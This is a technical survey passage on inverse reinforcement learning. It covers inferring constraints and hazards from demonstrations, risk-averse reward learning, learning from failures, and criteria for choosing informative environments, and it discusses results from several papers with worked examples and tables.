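Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows the expert's reward and needs to infer only the constraints. They model the expert as entropy-regularised in a deterministic environment. If a constraint rules out paths with total probability m, each remaining path becomes 1/(1 − m) times as likely. The constraint that makes the demonstrations most likely is therefore the one that rules out the paths with the largest total probability without ruling out anything the expert did.

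In the earlier lava example with β = 5, the short route through the lava has a probability of 70.2% under a model without hazards. Compared with that model, banning lava multiplies the likelihood of each observed detour by 3.35. A penalty of −1 multiplies it by 3.30, so these detours hardly help distinguish a ban from a moderate penalty.

Every extra ban that the demonstrations don't violate raises their likelihood or leaves it unchanged, so banning everything the expert didn't do scores best. A designer can prevent this by supplying a short list of plausible bans or by using an objective that subtracts a penalty for each ban, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. Scobee and Sastry instead add one ban at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the next would barely improve the match between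 predicted and observed paths. They prove that this greedy choice always removes at least 63% as much probability as the best set with the same number of bans.

In a test on a 9-by-9 grid, the expert walked from one bottom corner to the other and preferred short paths. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified banned squares, a banned action and a banned type of terrain. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an expert heading right would almost never make that move anyway.

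A second test used 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry first learned the walkers' reward from recordings in the empty room, then looked for bans that explained the paths around the obstacle. This comparison works because the empty-room recordings show where people would have walked without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle but left some of its cells unbanned, because the bans it had already chosen made visits to those cells unlikely. It also banned three free cells.

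The method can't handle lapses by the expert, because a single demonstration that crosses a hazard rules out a ban on it, however many others avoid it. A Bayesian learner that used a penalty instead of a ban would only assign the hazard a lower probability.

### One constraint shared by many tasks

Seeing the expert perform several tasks makes the learner less likely to mistake an unvisited place for a forbidden one. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, assume that the learner knows each task's reward and that all tasks have the same dynamics and the same constraint. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is serving food or clearing the table. Their algorithm trains a policy for each task to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, then chooses the constraint that best separates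 these policies' behaviour from the expert's, and repeats. Behaviour that earns the policies reward but that the expert never shows is therefore likely to be treated as unsafe.

They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one carried a penalty that the learner had to discover. Each of the ten tasks led from a starting position on the left to a cell in the rightmost column. A constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking their maximum, also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze.

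Kim and colleagues also prove when the demonstrations determine the constraint exactly, up to scale. With |S| states and |A| actions, the learner needs |S| × |A| expert policies, none of them a mixture of the others. Obeying the constraint must also reduce every one of these experts' reward, because an expert who loses nothing by obeying provides no evidence of a ban. Even a board with eleven squares and four moves would need 44 such policies. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too ambitious, so they prove a weaker guarantee. With enough tasks drawn at random, the learned constraint keeps the agent nearly as safe as the expert on average over new tasks from the same source. Because this guarantee holds only on average, the agent may still enter an unrecognised hazard on a rare task.

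The learner may not know what each expert wanted. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) get around this by building a set of behaviours that are guaranteed to be safe. If two policies both stay within a limit on expected cost, so does any random mixture of them. The learner can therefore choose the best mixture for its own task without knowing the experts' rewards or the dynamics. In gridworlds and a driving simulation, the learned constraints transferred safely to new tasks and environments, while alternatives based on inverse reinforcement learning often produced unsafe policies. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only repeat what experts have already done and may perform very poorly on a new task. The mixtures are safe because they exclude everything the experts didn't demonstrate, including many harmless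 behaviours.

### Constraints and changed dynamics

A constraint learned under one set of dynamics may rule out more than the hazard itself. Suppose the square in front of the lava is icy, and anyone who steps on it slides into the lava. The expert avoids the ice as strictly as the lava, so the demonstrations give a learner no basis for distinguishing the two. If the ice later melts, the learned constraint still rules out that square, even though it is now harmless.

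In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove the general result that the learned constraint matches the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is inevitable, provided that the demonstrations cover all the safe states. The tube is larger than the failure set, which contains only the states where something has already gone wrong. An expert who must avoid the failure set can never enter the tube either, so the two constraints lead to identical behaviour.

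Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle. The agile car could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the clumsy one. They learned a constraint for each car from demonstrations of about 200 tasks, then compared it with a tube they had computed numerically. The constraints roughly matched the tubes, and the clumsy car's constraint was larger because that car has to begin turning earlier.

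Whether a learned constraint transfers safely and efficiently from one car to another depends on how agile each car is. A very agile car can dodge at the last moment, so the constraint learned from its demonstrations is little larger than the obstacle itself, and any car can use that constraint with its own dynamics. A constraint learned from a clumsy car makes an agile car keep an unnecessary distance. A constraint learned from a moderately agile car also makes a clumsy car too cautious, because the clumsy car treats the learned margin as part of the obstacle and adds another margin around it.

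This problem doesn't arise when only the surroundings change and the robot moves as before. In *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023), a robot learned to carry a tray safely and still did so around a T-shaped object that was missing from the demonstrations. *ILCL* (2025) applies constraints learned on three tasks to 18 randomly generated environments, which tests transfer more widely but doesn't isolate a change in how the robot moves.

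As a remedy, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one constraint for each set of dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. In the ice example, the expert on the dry board can step on the square in front of the lava, so only the lava remains forbidden. They leave testing this to future work. However, if the learner wrongly clears a real hazard in even one environment, the final constraint omits that hazard. For rewards, the theorems on principal angles already limit the loss from transfer to any dynamics.

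### Hazards absent from every demonstration

If no environment contained lava, the expert never had to avoid it, so no method can infer the penalty for lava from the expert's behaviour. The learner can still detect that the penalty is uncertain.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this with a gridworld called Lavaland, where the evidence is a reward function written by a designer. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and imagines a training environment of 70% dirt and 30% grass. The robot is then used in an environment with 5% lava, which the designer forgot. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through the lava.

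Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes the designer probably chose a reward that leads to good behaviour *in the training environment*. A reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there, so both stay plausible. One way to approximate the posterior over true rewards is to plan with the written reward in the training environment, treat the resulting paths as expert demonstrations and apply ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Like a learner that watches an expert in a single environment, the method therefore cannot tell the two rewards apart, but it represents this ambiguity as uncertainty.

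The uncertainty helps only if the planner uses it, and planning with the posterior mean discards it. If positive and negative values for lava are equally likely, the mean is zero and the robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw sample rewards from the posterior and choose the path whose worst-case reward is highest. They found that taking the worst sample separately at each step was more robust than taking one worst sample for the whole path, probably because one sample rarely contains the worst value for every terrain.

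In the simple versions of Lavaland, where the robot has a separate feature for lava, it reliably avoided lava. This included a version in which two sensors had always agreed during training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements per square and no lava feature, and it still mostly avoided lava. All methods did much worse when the designer's reward used a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

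Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, applied the idea to demonstrations. A person drove a simulated ground robot through part of a village and stayed almost entirely on asphalt. That part had no mud, but the three test scenarios did. The robot drove each scenario five times with each learned reward.

| Method | Reward for grass | Reward for mud | Time in mud, by scenario | Path length, by scenario |
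|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy learning | −0.30 | 0.00 | 31%, 17%, 90% | 327, 267, 465 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | −0.26 | −0.69 | 21%, 0%, 0% | 336, 436, 455 |
| Bayesian, informed prior | −0.69 | −1.25 | 6%, 0%, 0% | 343, 431, 493 |

The maximum-entropy method left the reward for mud at its initial value of zero, which was higher than the reward for grass. The Bayesian robots avoided mud completely in two scenarios, though their path was over 60% longer in one of them.

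The robots avoided mud largely because of the candidate rewards, not because of risk aversion. Ellis and colleagues assign a terrain its lowest possible reward if its uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 0.99, and otherwise use the posterior mean. The uncertainty about mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so the cautious rule never applied. The candidate rewards were −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5 before any demonstration. If the range had been centred on zero, the mean for mud would probably have been close to zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have triggered the rule with the uniform prior, but grass and mud would then have received the same reward of −2.

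### When caution stops the agent

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection themselves, with the example of a giant pot of gold. Where most things are new, such a robot may find no acceptable plan.

Part of the answer is that worst-case planning, unlike planning with an average of the sampled rewards, is sensitive to what is given a value of zero. If the planner gives the starting state a value of zero under every sampled reward, the robot tends to stay where it is whenever it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by giving the average behaviour from training a value of zero, so that the robot falls back on familiar behaviour. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation, and this one requires that familiar behaviour is still possible.

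A planner can also ignore the most extreme possibilities. *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) samples rewards from the posterior, computes a policy's regret under each one and uses a high percentile of the results, with a margin for sampling error. A robot that lifts patients could ask for more demonstrations until this percentile was low enough. The method works well when the demonstrations have made the extreme rewards improbable. If the demonstrations never include a hazard, they can't rule out extreme rewards for it, so the percentile depends on the prior.

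Measuring regret instead of reward can reverse the decision. Suppose an unfamiliar square is equally likely to be worth −1, 0 or 1, and that it replaces the hazard in the layout whose detour arrives at step 8. Crossing is worth −0.1 in the worst case and the detour is always worth 0.48, so a planner that maximises worst-case reward takes the detour. But a planner that minimises worst-case regret crosses, because crossing has a regret of at most 0.58, while the detour has a regret of 1.42 if the square is worth 1. If the square could also be worth −10, the possible regret of crossing rises to 9.58 and this planner also takes the detour. Both rules still require a judgement about how bad an unknown thing might be compared with how good.

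The most useful thing the robot can do is ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, and a demonstration with the unfamiliar terrain in the expert's way could provide the same information. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that generates informative demonstrations about unknown constraints, and reports tests on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm. Asking takes an expert's time, and the robot needs something safe to do while it waits.

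### Learning from failures

A recorded failure can reveal a hazard even when no expert takes a long detour to avoid it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) uses both successful and failed demonstrations. Its algorithm searches for a reward whose policy encounters each feature about as often as the expert does, while favouring feature frequencies that differ from those in the failures. It gives the failures almost no weight at first and increases that weight gradually to keep learning stable.

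In a simulated grid with a target and a moving obstacle, the reward learned from successes alone was flat around the obstacle. When failures were added, the learned reward clearly dipped there. The resulting policies also did better from new starting states, even when the successes started from 2,000 different states and the failures from only five. The method still helped when the failed runs reached the target as well as hitting the obstacle, so failures can be useful even when they are partly correct.

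For a real telepresence robot, Shiarlis and colleagues recorded 47 drives in which an expert approached someone while politely avoiding another person. They collected 59 failures in a simulator, where a driver could run into people without hurting anyone. Combining the data improved performance by the standard of the successful drives, but made no clear difference to how well the robot avoided the bad behaviour. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knew the true reward, so they scored the policies with rewards they had learned from the same two sets of drives.

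Labelling a demonstration "failed" doesn't show which step was the mistake. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021), the user writes the safety requirements in a formal language. A program can then penalise only the states where a failed demonstration breaks a requirement and ignore the rest, which may be good. This requires the user to know the hazard already.

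When an expert fails by accident, its actions can still show what it was trying to do. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, describe an agent that heads for a yellow square while a wind pushes it off course. It never completes the task, but its attempted moves suggest that it wants to reach yellow and avoid red. Their method infers a yes-or-no rule such as "avoid lava", which still applies when the layout or the dynamics change, although it then permits different paths. The learner has to know about the wind, or it could mistake a slip into the lava for a decision to go there.

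## Choosing environments that reveal the most about the reward

A learner that can request another demonstration has to choose the environment in which the expert will act. Another demonstration in a familiar maze may add nothing, but adding a well-placed wall can force the expert to reveal a preference. An environment is informative if the expert would behave differently there under different reward functions that the learner still considers plausible. Researchers have turned this idea into several criteria, which often rank environments similarly, but their rankings can differ greatly when the expert is noisy or indifferent.

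### Halving the range of possible rewards

Every choice by an optimal expert limits what the reward can be, so the learner can narrow it down as in a guessing game with yes-or-no answers. In the earlier example of a hazard on the direct route to a goal, suppose the learner already knows that the hazard's reward p lies between −1 and 0. If the only detour reaches the goal at step 3, the expert's choice shows whether p is above or below −0.09, and choosing the detour rules out only 9% of the range. If the detour reaches the goal at step 10, the threshold is −0.51, and either choice rules out about half.

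Amin and Singh apply this to whole reward functions. Let K be the set of rewards that fit all the demonstrations so far, and K(E, π) the set that fits policy π in environment E. Their greedy rule picks the environment that maximises

min [Vol(K) − Vol(K ∩ K(E, π))],

where the minimum runs over the policies that some reward in K would make optimal in E. The learner thus picks the environment with the largest guaranteed cut in the volume of K, whatever the expert turns out to do. If some rewards are more plausible than others, prior probability can replace volume.

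Suppose the best strategy can guarantee a cut of size OPT with n environments. Amin and Singh prove that the greedy rule comes within ε of that cut with n ln(OPT/ε) environments, so getting within 1% of the best may take 4.6 times as many. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an environment never removes more volume late in the sequence than it would have earlier. Computing the exact maximum is infeasible in practice, so they sample environments and rewards and optimise over the samples.

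A learner that can choose any dynamics needs few environments. Amin and Singh's algorithm for this case has two stages. In the first, the learner pairs up the states and lets the expert, in each state, either stay or move to the partner state. The preferred state of each pair goes into the next round, so finding the best of 100 states takes seven rounds. A similar procedure finds the worst. In the second stage, the expert can either stay in state s forever or accept a gamble that leads to the best state forever with probability q and to the worst state forever otherwise. An expert who accepts reveals that s is worth at most q, on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. The learner then adjusts q for each state and repeats, so each new environment halves the range of possible rewards for every state. About 20 environments are enough to find 100 rewards to within 1% of their range.

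This depends on seeing the expert's whole policy each time. A single walk in the second stage reveals only the choice in its starting state, so the learner would need a separate walk for every state and every value of q. Also, few real environments can be rebuilt this freely. Adding a wall to a maze, for example, can't make a robot jump from one corner to another.

### When somebody else picks the tasks

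A designer can sometimes add a known reward to a task more easily than change its dynamics. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the expert's reward into an unknown part, which is the same in every task, and a known part for the current task. For a driver who is parallel parking, getting into the space is the known part, and not boxing in the neighbours comes from the unknown part. A learner that can set the known part can run new tasks without changing the dynamics. In each state, the expert either stays or moves to a reference state worth 0, and the learner adds a bonus b(s) for staying. The expert stays if R(s) + b(s) is above zero, so the learner can find R(s) by adjusting the bonus. The number of demonstrations needed for accuracy ε grows only with log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of states.

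Often the learner has no say in which tasks come up. Amin and colleagues then let it act first, and the expert demonstrates only if the learner's policy loses more than ε. The learner encloses all the rewards that are still possible in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and plans with the reward at its centre. A correction shows that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the centre, so the learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With d unknown numbers in the reward, this procedure makes at most

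2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes, however awkward the sequence of tasks. For ten unknowns and a tolerated loss of 0.1, that is about 1,065 mistakes, so the bound is of little comfort if mistakes are costly. No algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε) in the worst case.

Comparing the two settings overstates the value of choosing tasks, because the demonstrations also differ. When the learner chooses, the expert may start in any state, and the learner sees how often the expert's policy visits each one. One demonstration therefore gives information about every state, whereas each task in the worst-case sequence gives information about only one.

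The bound on mistakes also doesn't imply that the learner finds the reward. If the same task comes up every day, one correction can end the mistakes, and the learner then learns nothing more about the reward. When Amin and colleagues replace complete policies with recorded trajectories, they have the expert start from the state where the learner went wrong, because an expert who started from the usual state might never reach it, and the demonstration would then be irrelevant to the mistake.

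### Unpredictable behaviour is not always informative

These algorithms assume an optimal expert. If the expert makes mistakes, a single choice no longer rules out any reward function, so the learner needs a criterion based on probabilities. An obvious candidate is the entropy of the expert's predicted behaviour, on the reasoning that the learner will learn something by watching an expert it can't predict.

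Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, in *AMBER* (2024), present an information-theoretic algorithm that generates environments for demonstrations, and report that it improves reward learning. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin and colleagues, 2026) describes AMBER as maximising the entropy of behaviour. A demonstration helps when behaviour is unpredictable because the learner does not know the reward. But such a criterion may also select environments where the learner already knows that the expert is indifferent and will choose at random, and a demonstration there does not help.

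Expected information gain separates the two. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a candidate environment E as

EIG(E) = Σ P(R | D) Σ P(τ | R, E) log [P(τ | R, E) / P(τ | E, D)],

where the sums run over rewards R and possible demonstrations τ, and D stands for the demonstrations so far. The denominator is the probability of τ averaged over all the plausible rewards. The same quantity equals the entropy of the predicted behaviour minus the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew the reward. Subtracting that second term removes the randomness that comes from the expert.

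Kleine Buening and colleagues use a criterion based on performance instead. The Bayesian regret of a policy π is the loss the learner expects from following it:

BR(E, π) = Σ P(R | D) [V⋆(R, E) − V^π(R, E)].

For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret, which is the best policy for the posterior mean reward. It then requests a demonstration in the environment where this minimum regret is highest, a criterion called maximin Bayesian regret. High regret means that the plausible rewards favour different policies, so a competent expert's behaviour there should help distinguish between those rewards.

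The lava example from the Bayesian calculations, with β = 5 and even odds on lava rewards of 0 and −1, shows how the three criteria differ. Unless the table lists different steps, the short route reaches the goal at step 2 and the long one at step 4.

| Board | Entropy of the choice | Expected information gain | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lava, two routes of equal length | 1.000 bit | 0 | 0 |
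| Lava on the long route | 0.611 bits | 0.16 bits | 0 |
| Lava on the short route | 0.942 bits | 0.44 bits | 0.09 |
| Lava on the short route, long route arrives at step 12 | 0.997 bits | 0.60 bits | 0.21 |

A learner that maximises entropy picks the board without lava, where it can't learn anything about lava. Under either of the other two criteria, it picks the board with the longest detour. Those two criteria differ on the second board, where the expert's choice carries some information but the short route is best whether or not lava is harmful. Ignoring such a board saves demonstrations if the learner will only act on boards from this set. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the maximin regret reaches zero, the posterior mean leads to an optimal policy in every environment in the set. On a board outside the set, the learner's remaining uncertainty about lava could still lead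 to a poor plan.

### A jail that attracts every query

Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld in which maximising entropy fails completely. It has 36 squares, a goal worth 100, and water, mud and lava whose rewards the learner doesn't know. The lower left corner is a "jail" that nobody can leave. Their method could in principle select the dynamics, but in these experiments the learner selects only the expert's starting square.

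An earlier criterion by Kweon and colleagues adds up the entropy of the predicted actions along a demonstration. An expert in jail has five actions, all with the same result, and chooses among them at random, so the entropy is as high as possible. A learner using this criterion therefore requests demonstrations from the jail every time, even though the expected information gain there is zero because the expert would behave the same way under every reward.

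*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 random combinations of rewards. The entropy criterion always chose the jail, and the learner found out nothing useful. Learners that maximised information gain had an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 cases. On grids with a random reward in every square, the entropy criterion did better than random choice at first and then stalled, probably because most of the remaining entropy came from the expert's randomness.

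The same paper introduces a second kind of information gain for a learner that only needs to act well. For each state and action, the learner's current policy may be right, nearly right or wrong compared with that action. The learner chooses the demonstration expected to reveal the most about which of these is true, so it stops investigating a hazard once it has learned to stay away. On a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting squares, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero regret by the fiftieth query. Maximising information about the reward itself led to higher regret, because many squares don't matter to an agent starting from those two. When every square was a possible start, the two approaches did about equally well.

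Bajgar and colleagues also prove a limit on how many demonstrations the learner needs before its policy loses at most ε with probability 1 − δ. With |S| states and |A| actions, the limit is

4h |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| / (δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²),

where h measures the initial uncertainty. For a 36-square grid with five actions, β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 200 billion. The theorem is useful because it excludes anything like the jail, where learning never gets going. It says nothing realistic about the time required.

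Calculating information gain takes a lot of simulation. The learner draws rewards from the posterior, simulates an expert for each one and compares the probabilities of the simulated walks. Bajgar and colleagues reduce this work by simulating more walks from starting squares that look promising, and their method matched the simple one with about half the computation. They also found that a whole walk reveals more than a single action, but less than the same number of actions in separately chosen states. Whether to ask for walks therefore depends on how much effort they take from the expert. For example, a driver can easily drive for five minutes, but would find it tedious to label hundreds of unrelated traffic scenes.

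### Three goals and movable walls

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested maximin regret in a maze where the learner can change the dynamics by adding, removing or moving obstacles. The maze has three goal squares worth 1 and several strips of lava worth −1, all in fixed positions, and γ is 0.9. The learner sees two demonstrations in each maze it picks and updates its posterior over the reward of every square. After three rounds, or six demonstrations, the researchers mapped the posterior mean.

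For comparison, one learner saw the expert in the same maze three times, and another saw the expert in three random mazes, where each square had an obstacle with probability 0.3. In the fixed maze, the expert always went to the nearest goal, in the top right corner, so the map showed only that goal. The random mazes also failed to reveal all the goals, let alone the lava. With chosen mazes, the map showed all three goals and the lava strips.

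The chosen mazes worked because the learner used what it already knew. Once it has found the goal in the top right corner, it can plan well in any maze where that goal is easy to reach, so its regret is low there. Its regret is highest in mazes where obstacles make the known goal hard to reach and it doesn't know where else to go. In those mazes, the expert walks to a goal that the learner hasn't found yet.

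According to the paper's main results, the learner located all the lava strips, but according to the caption of the introductory figure, it found "most lava squares". In a second maze, in the appendix, the learner again found all three goals after three rounds but only some of the lava. The result for the goals is firmer, as expected, because hazards are harder to infer.

These maps come from individual runs, and another draw of random mazes could have done better or worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that they can only show examples. In their appendix, they partly address this with a run of eight random mazes with no obstacles near the start, so none shut the expert in. The learner still didn't find all three goals, because the best route kept leading to the top right corner. This is a fairer test of random choice, but it is still one sequence of mazes in one layout, and a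 layout with three goals at different distances suits a learner that can block the nearest one.

Another experiment in the appendix provides better evidence. It used five randomly generated problems with 50 states and 4 actions. The learner chose among 15 possible sets of transition probabilities for each state, saw one demonstration per round for ten rounds, and then planned in 500 test environments. Averaged over the five problems, choosing environments by maximin regret led to a lower loss than random choice or a fixed environment in every round. It also did slightly better than the fixed-environment learner in the environment where that learner had seen its demonstrations. Five problems is a small sample, but this test measures regret under new dynamics, which the maps don't. Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted the criterion to simulated robots, with mixed results.

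### Measuring information by curvature

Maximin regret has no guarantee on the number of demonstrations it needs, and it requires a lot of planning because the learner must solve every candidate environment for many plausible rewards. Villin and colleagues replace the posterior with a single reward estimate and ask how sensitive the expert's behaviour is to small changes in that estimate.

They assume an entropy-regularised expert and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ. Let V⋆(θ, E) be the highest value the expert can achieve in environment E, including the entropy bonus. The information in E is the matrix of second derivatives of this value:

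H_E(θ) = ∇²V⋆(θ, E).

The first derivative of V⋆ with respect to a feature's weight is the amount of that feature the expert expects to collect. The second derivative therefore measures how much the expert's behaviour shifts when the weight changes. If it is zero in some direction, changing the reward in that direction doesn't affect how the expert acts, so no number of demonstrations in E can reveal that part of the reward. Potential shaping and rewards in unreachable states can both produce such directions.

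When the expert chooses once between crossing a lava square and taking a detour, and crosses with probability q, the curvature for the lava's reward is η q(1 − q). η is the inverse of the weight on the entropy bonus, so a higher η means a more decisive expert. The curvature is highest at q = 1/2, where the expert is most undecided, so this criterion leads to the same kind of question as halving the range. With η = 5 and an estimated lava reward of −0.5, the curvature on the four boards in the table is 0, 0.16, 0.68 and 1.19, which ranks them in the same order as expected information gain. The board without lava scores zero, even though the expert is just as undecided there, because neither route crosses lava.

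The learner must also take account of what it already knows. Let H_k be the sum of the information matrices of the first k environments it has chosen. The information gain of a new environment is

g_k(E) = max (vᵀ H_E v) / (vᵀ H_k v),

where the maximum is over the directions v that at least one available environment can reveal. Suppose the learner has 10 units of information about goals and 0.1 about lava. An environment that adds one unit about goals then has a gain of 0.1, and one that adds 0.1 about lava has a gain of 1. The experiments used a variant that takes all directions into account, instead of only the one with the highest ratio.

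The curvature depends on the reward, which the learner doesn't know yet, so a bad first estimate could send it to the wrong environments. The algorithm therefore has two phases:

1. The learner goes through the available environments in turn, a procedure called round-robin, until its estimate is reliable enough.
2. From then on, it calculates each environment's gain with the current estimate, asks for a demonstration where the gain is highest and updates the estimate.

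### Two theorems on transfer

Both theorems in Villin and colleagues' paper limit the loss from planning with the learned reward instead of the true one. The first covers the environments available for demonstrations. Suppose the learner has gone through n rounds with m demonstrations each, at most half of them in the first phase. With high probability, and apart from logarithmic factors, the loss in every available environment is at most of the order of

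d⋆ d_U / (nm).

Here d_U is the number of independent directions in the reward that the available environments can reveal, and d⋆ is a similar number adjusted for noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore roughly halves the bound. The number of available environments affects only the length of the first phase and doesn't appear in the bound. If the learner uses round-robin throughout, the corresponding bound replaces d_U with the number of environments, because the learner keeps returning to environments from which it can learn nothing more about the reward.

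The second theorem covers any environment E, including those where the expert never acted. The bound becomes

d⋆ d_U / (nm) + g⊥(E) B²,

again apart from constants and logarithms. B limits the size of the reward weights, and g⊥(E) is the curvature of E in the directions that no available environment reveals. More demonstrations shrink the first term but leave the second alone. If none of the training boards has any lava, clever selection among them can't help on a board that does. Somebody has to add a board with lava to the set.

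The first phase is a weak point of this theory. Villin and colleagues used about 33 demonstrations for this phase in their tests, but with the same settings, the theorem's formula requires more than ten million. They say the bound is conservative and treat the length of the phase as something to tune. The theorems show how the loss should shrink in the long run, but they don't explain the results with a hundred demonstrations.

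### Tests with ten environments and with a hundred mazes

The first tests used random problems with 20 states and 5 actions, and sets of ten environments. Villin and colleagues constructed four types of set using principal angles, which measure how much two environments differ in what they leave hidden about the reward. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

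When all ten environments revealed the same things, it made no difference which the learner chose. When they all differed from each other to a similar degree, active choice visited them about equally often, much like round-robin. Active choice mainly helped in sets where some environments were similar and others were distinct. In those sets, the learner favoured environments whose rewards transferred well to most of the others, along with the most isolated environment.

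They then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, with standard errors. "Active only" leaves out the round-robin phase, and "maximin regret" is the criterion of Kleine Buening and colleagues. The last three rows show the imitation methods behaviour cloning, GAIL and RIME. GAIL trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, and RIME imitates experts in several environments to get one robust policy.

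| Method | Trained on evenly diverse sets | Trained on unevenly diverse sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active only | 2.86 ± 0.02 | 12.63 ± 0.14 |
| Round-robin, then active | 2.93 ± 0.02 | 13.63 ± 0.15 |
| Maximin regret | 3.32 ± 0.02 | 16.52 ± 0.22 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 ± 0.02 | 19.59 ± 0.19 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 ± 0.16 | 24.36 ± 0.09 |
| Behaviour cloning | 15.05 ± 0.18 | 20.01 ± 0.10 |
| GAIL | 26.62 ± 0.37 | 96.06 ± 0.42 |
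| RIME | 4.91 ± 0.03 | 24.47 ± 0.34 |

Compared with round-robin, active choice reduced the worst loss by 36% in the unevenly diverse sets but by only 9% in the evenly diverse ones. A round-robin learner in an evenly diverse set did four times as well as the best active learner in an unevenly diverse one. The set of available environments mattered far more than how the learner chose among them, as one would expect from the second theorem.

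The evenly and unevenly diverse sets also differ in how diverse they are. Villin and colleagues searched for evenly diverse sets with a second principal angle of 45°, but the sets they found had an average angle of 0.03 radians, or about 2°. The average in the unevenly diverse sets was 33°. Both the amount of diversity and its evenness may contribute to the small gain in the evenly diverse sets.

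The second set of tests used mazes with 49 squares, where the agent earned a reward for waiting at one of three goals. The learner had 100 mazes to choose from, ranging from almost empty to so crowded that the goals were out of reach. Active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as round-robin did with 100. The two-phase version caught up after about 60. Active choice also did better when there were only 5 or 20 mazes to choose from.

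In both sets of tests, the round-robin phase that the theorems require made the results worse. On the unevenly diverse sets, using a third of the demonstrations for this phase raised the final loss by about 15%, and using all of them roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues suggest that active choice may already begin with environments that reveal something new, which would make a separate round-robin phase unnecessary.

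They also tried choosing all the environments in advance, which would suit an expert who is available only once. The learner then calculates the curvature as if the reward were zero everywhere. This worked almost as well on the 20-state problems, but in the mazes it did worse than round-robin. An expert with no reward wanders near the start, so the calculation probably gives little information about squares that a real expert would head straight for.

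### Can an unsolvable maze be useful?

About a third of the mazes in these tests had no route to any goal, and the active learner often picked them. However, Kleine Buening and colleagues say that such mazes "yield no information at all", and they consider it an advantage of maximin regret that it generally avoids them.

The disagreement comes mainly from what each side assumes about an expert with nothing to gain. An optimal expert who is shut in with no goal may do anything. It might walk to a corner and stay there, and the learner couldn't tell whether it prefers the corner or is indifferent. An entropy-regularised expert spreads its choices evenly when it is indifferent, so uneven choices mean that some reachable square or action is worth more than the others. Villin and colleagues say unsolvable mazes help for this reason, because when an expert wanders evenly through an open area, the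 learner can conclude that the reward is the same throughout.

An even split between two choices can be strong evidence that their rewards are equal. Suppose an entropy-regularised expert with η = 1 repeatedly chooses between two squares, and each choice affects only the next reward. If one square were worth 1 more than the other, the expert would choose it 73% of the time. An even split over 100 choices therefore multiplies the odds of equal rewards, relative to that alternative, by about 160,000. The maze demonstrations were 100 steps long, so even one contains many such choices.

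Villin and colleagues' theory does not cover deterministic experts, because without the entropy bonus the reward is no longer identifiable in the way their method requires. A very large η can approximate a deterministic expert, but the theory's bounds then become much weaker.

The claim that unsolvable mazes give "no information at all" is too strong, though, even for the expert in the 2024 study. Kleine Buening and colleagues model this expert as Boltzmann-rational and say that it chooses at random among equally good actions. It would also wander if it were shut in, and a Bayesian learner with the same model would become more confident that there is no goal among the squares the expert can reach. Such a maze still can't reveal where the goals are, and finding them was the purpose of the study.

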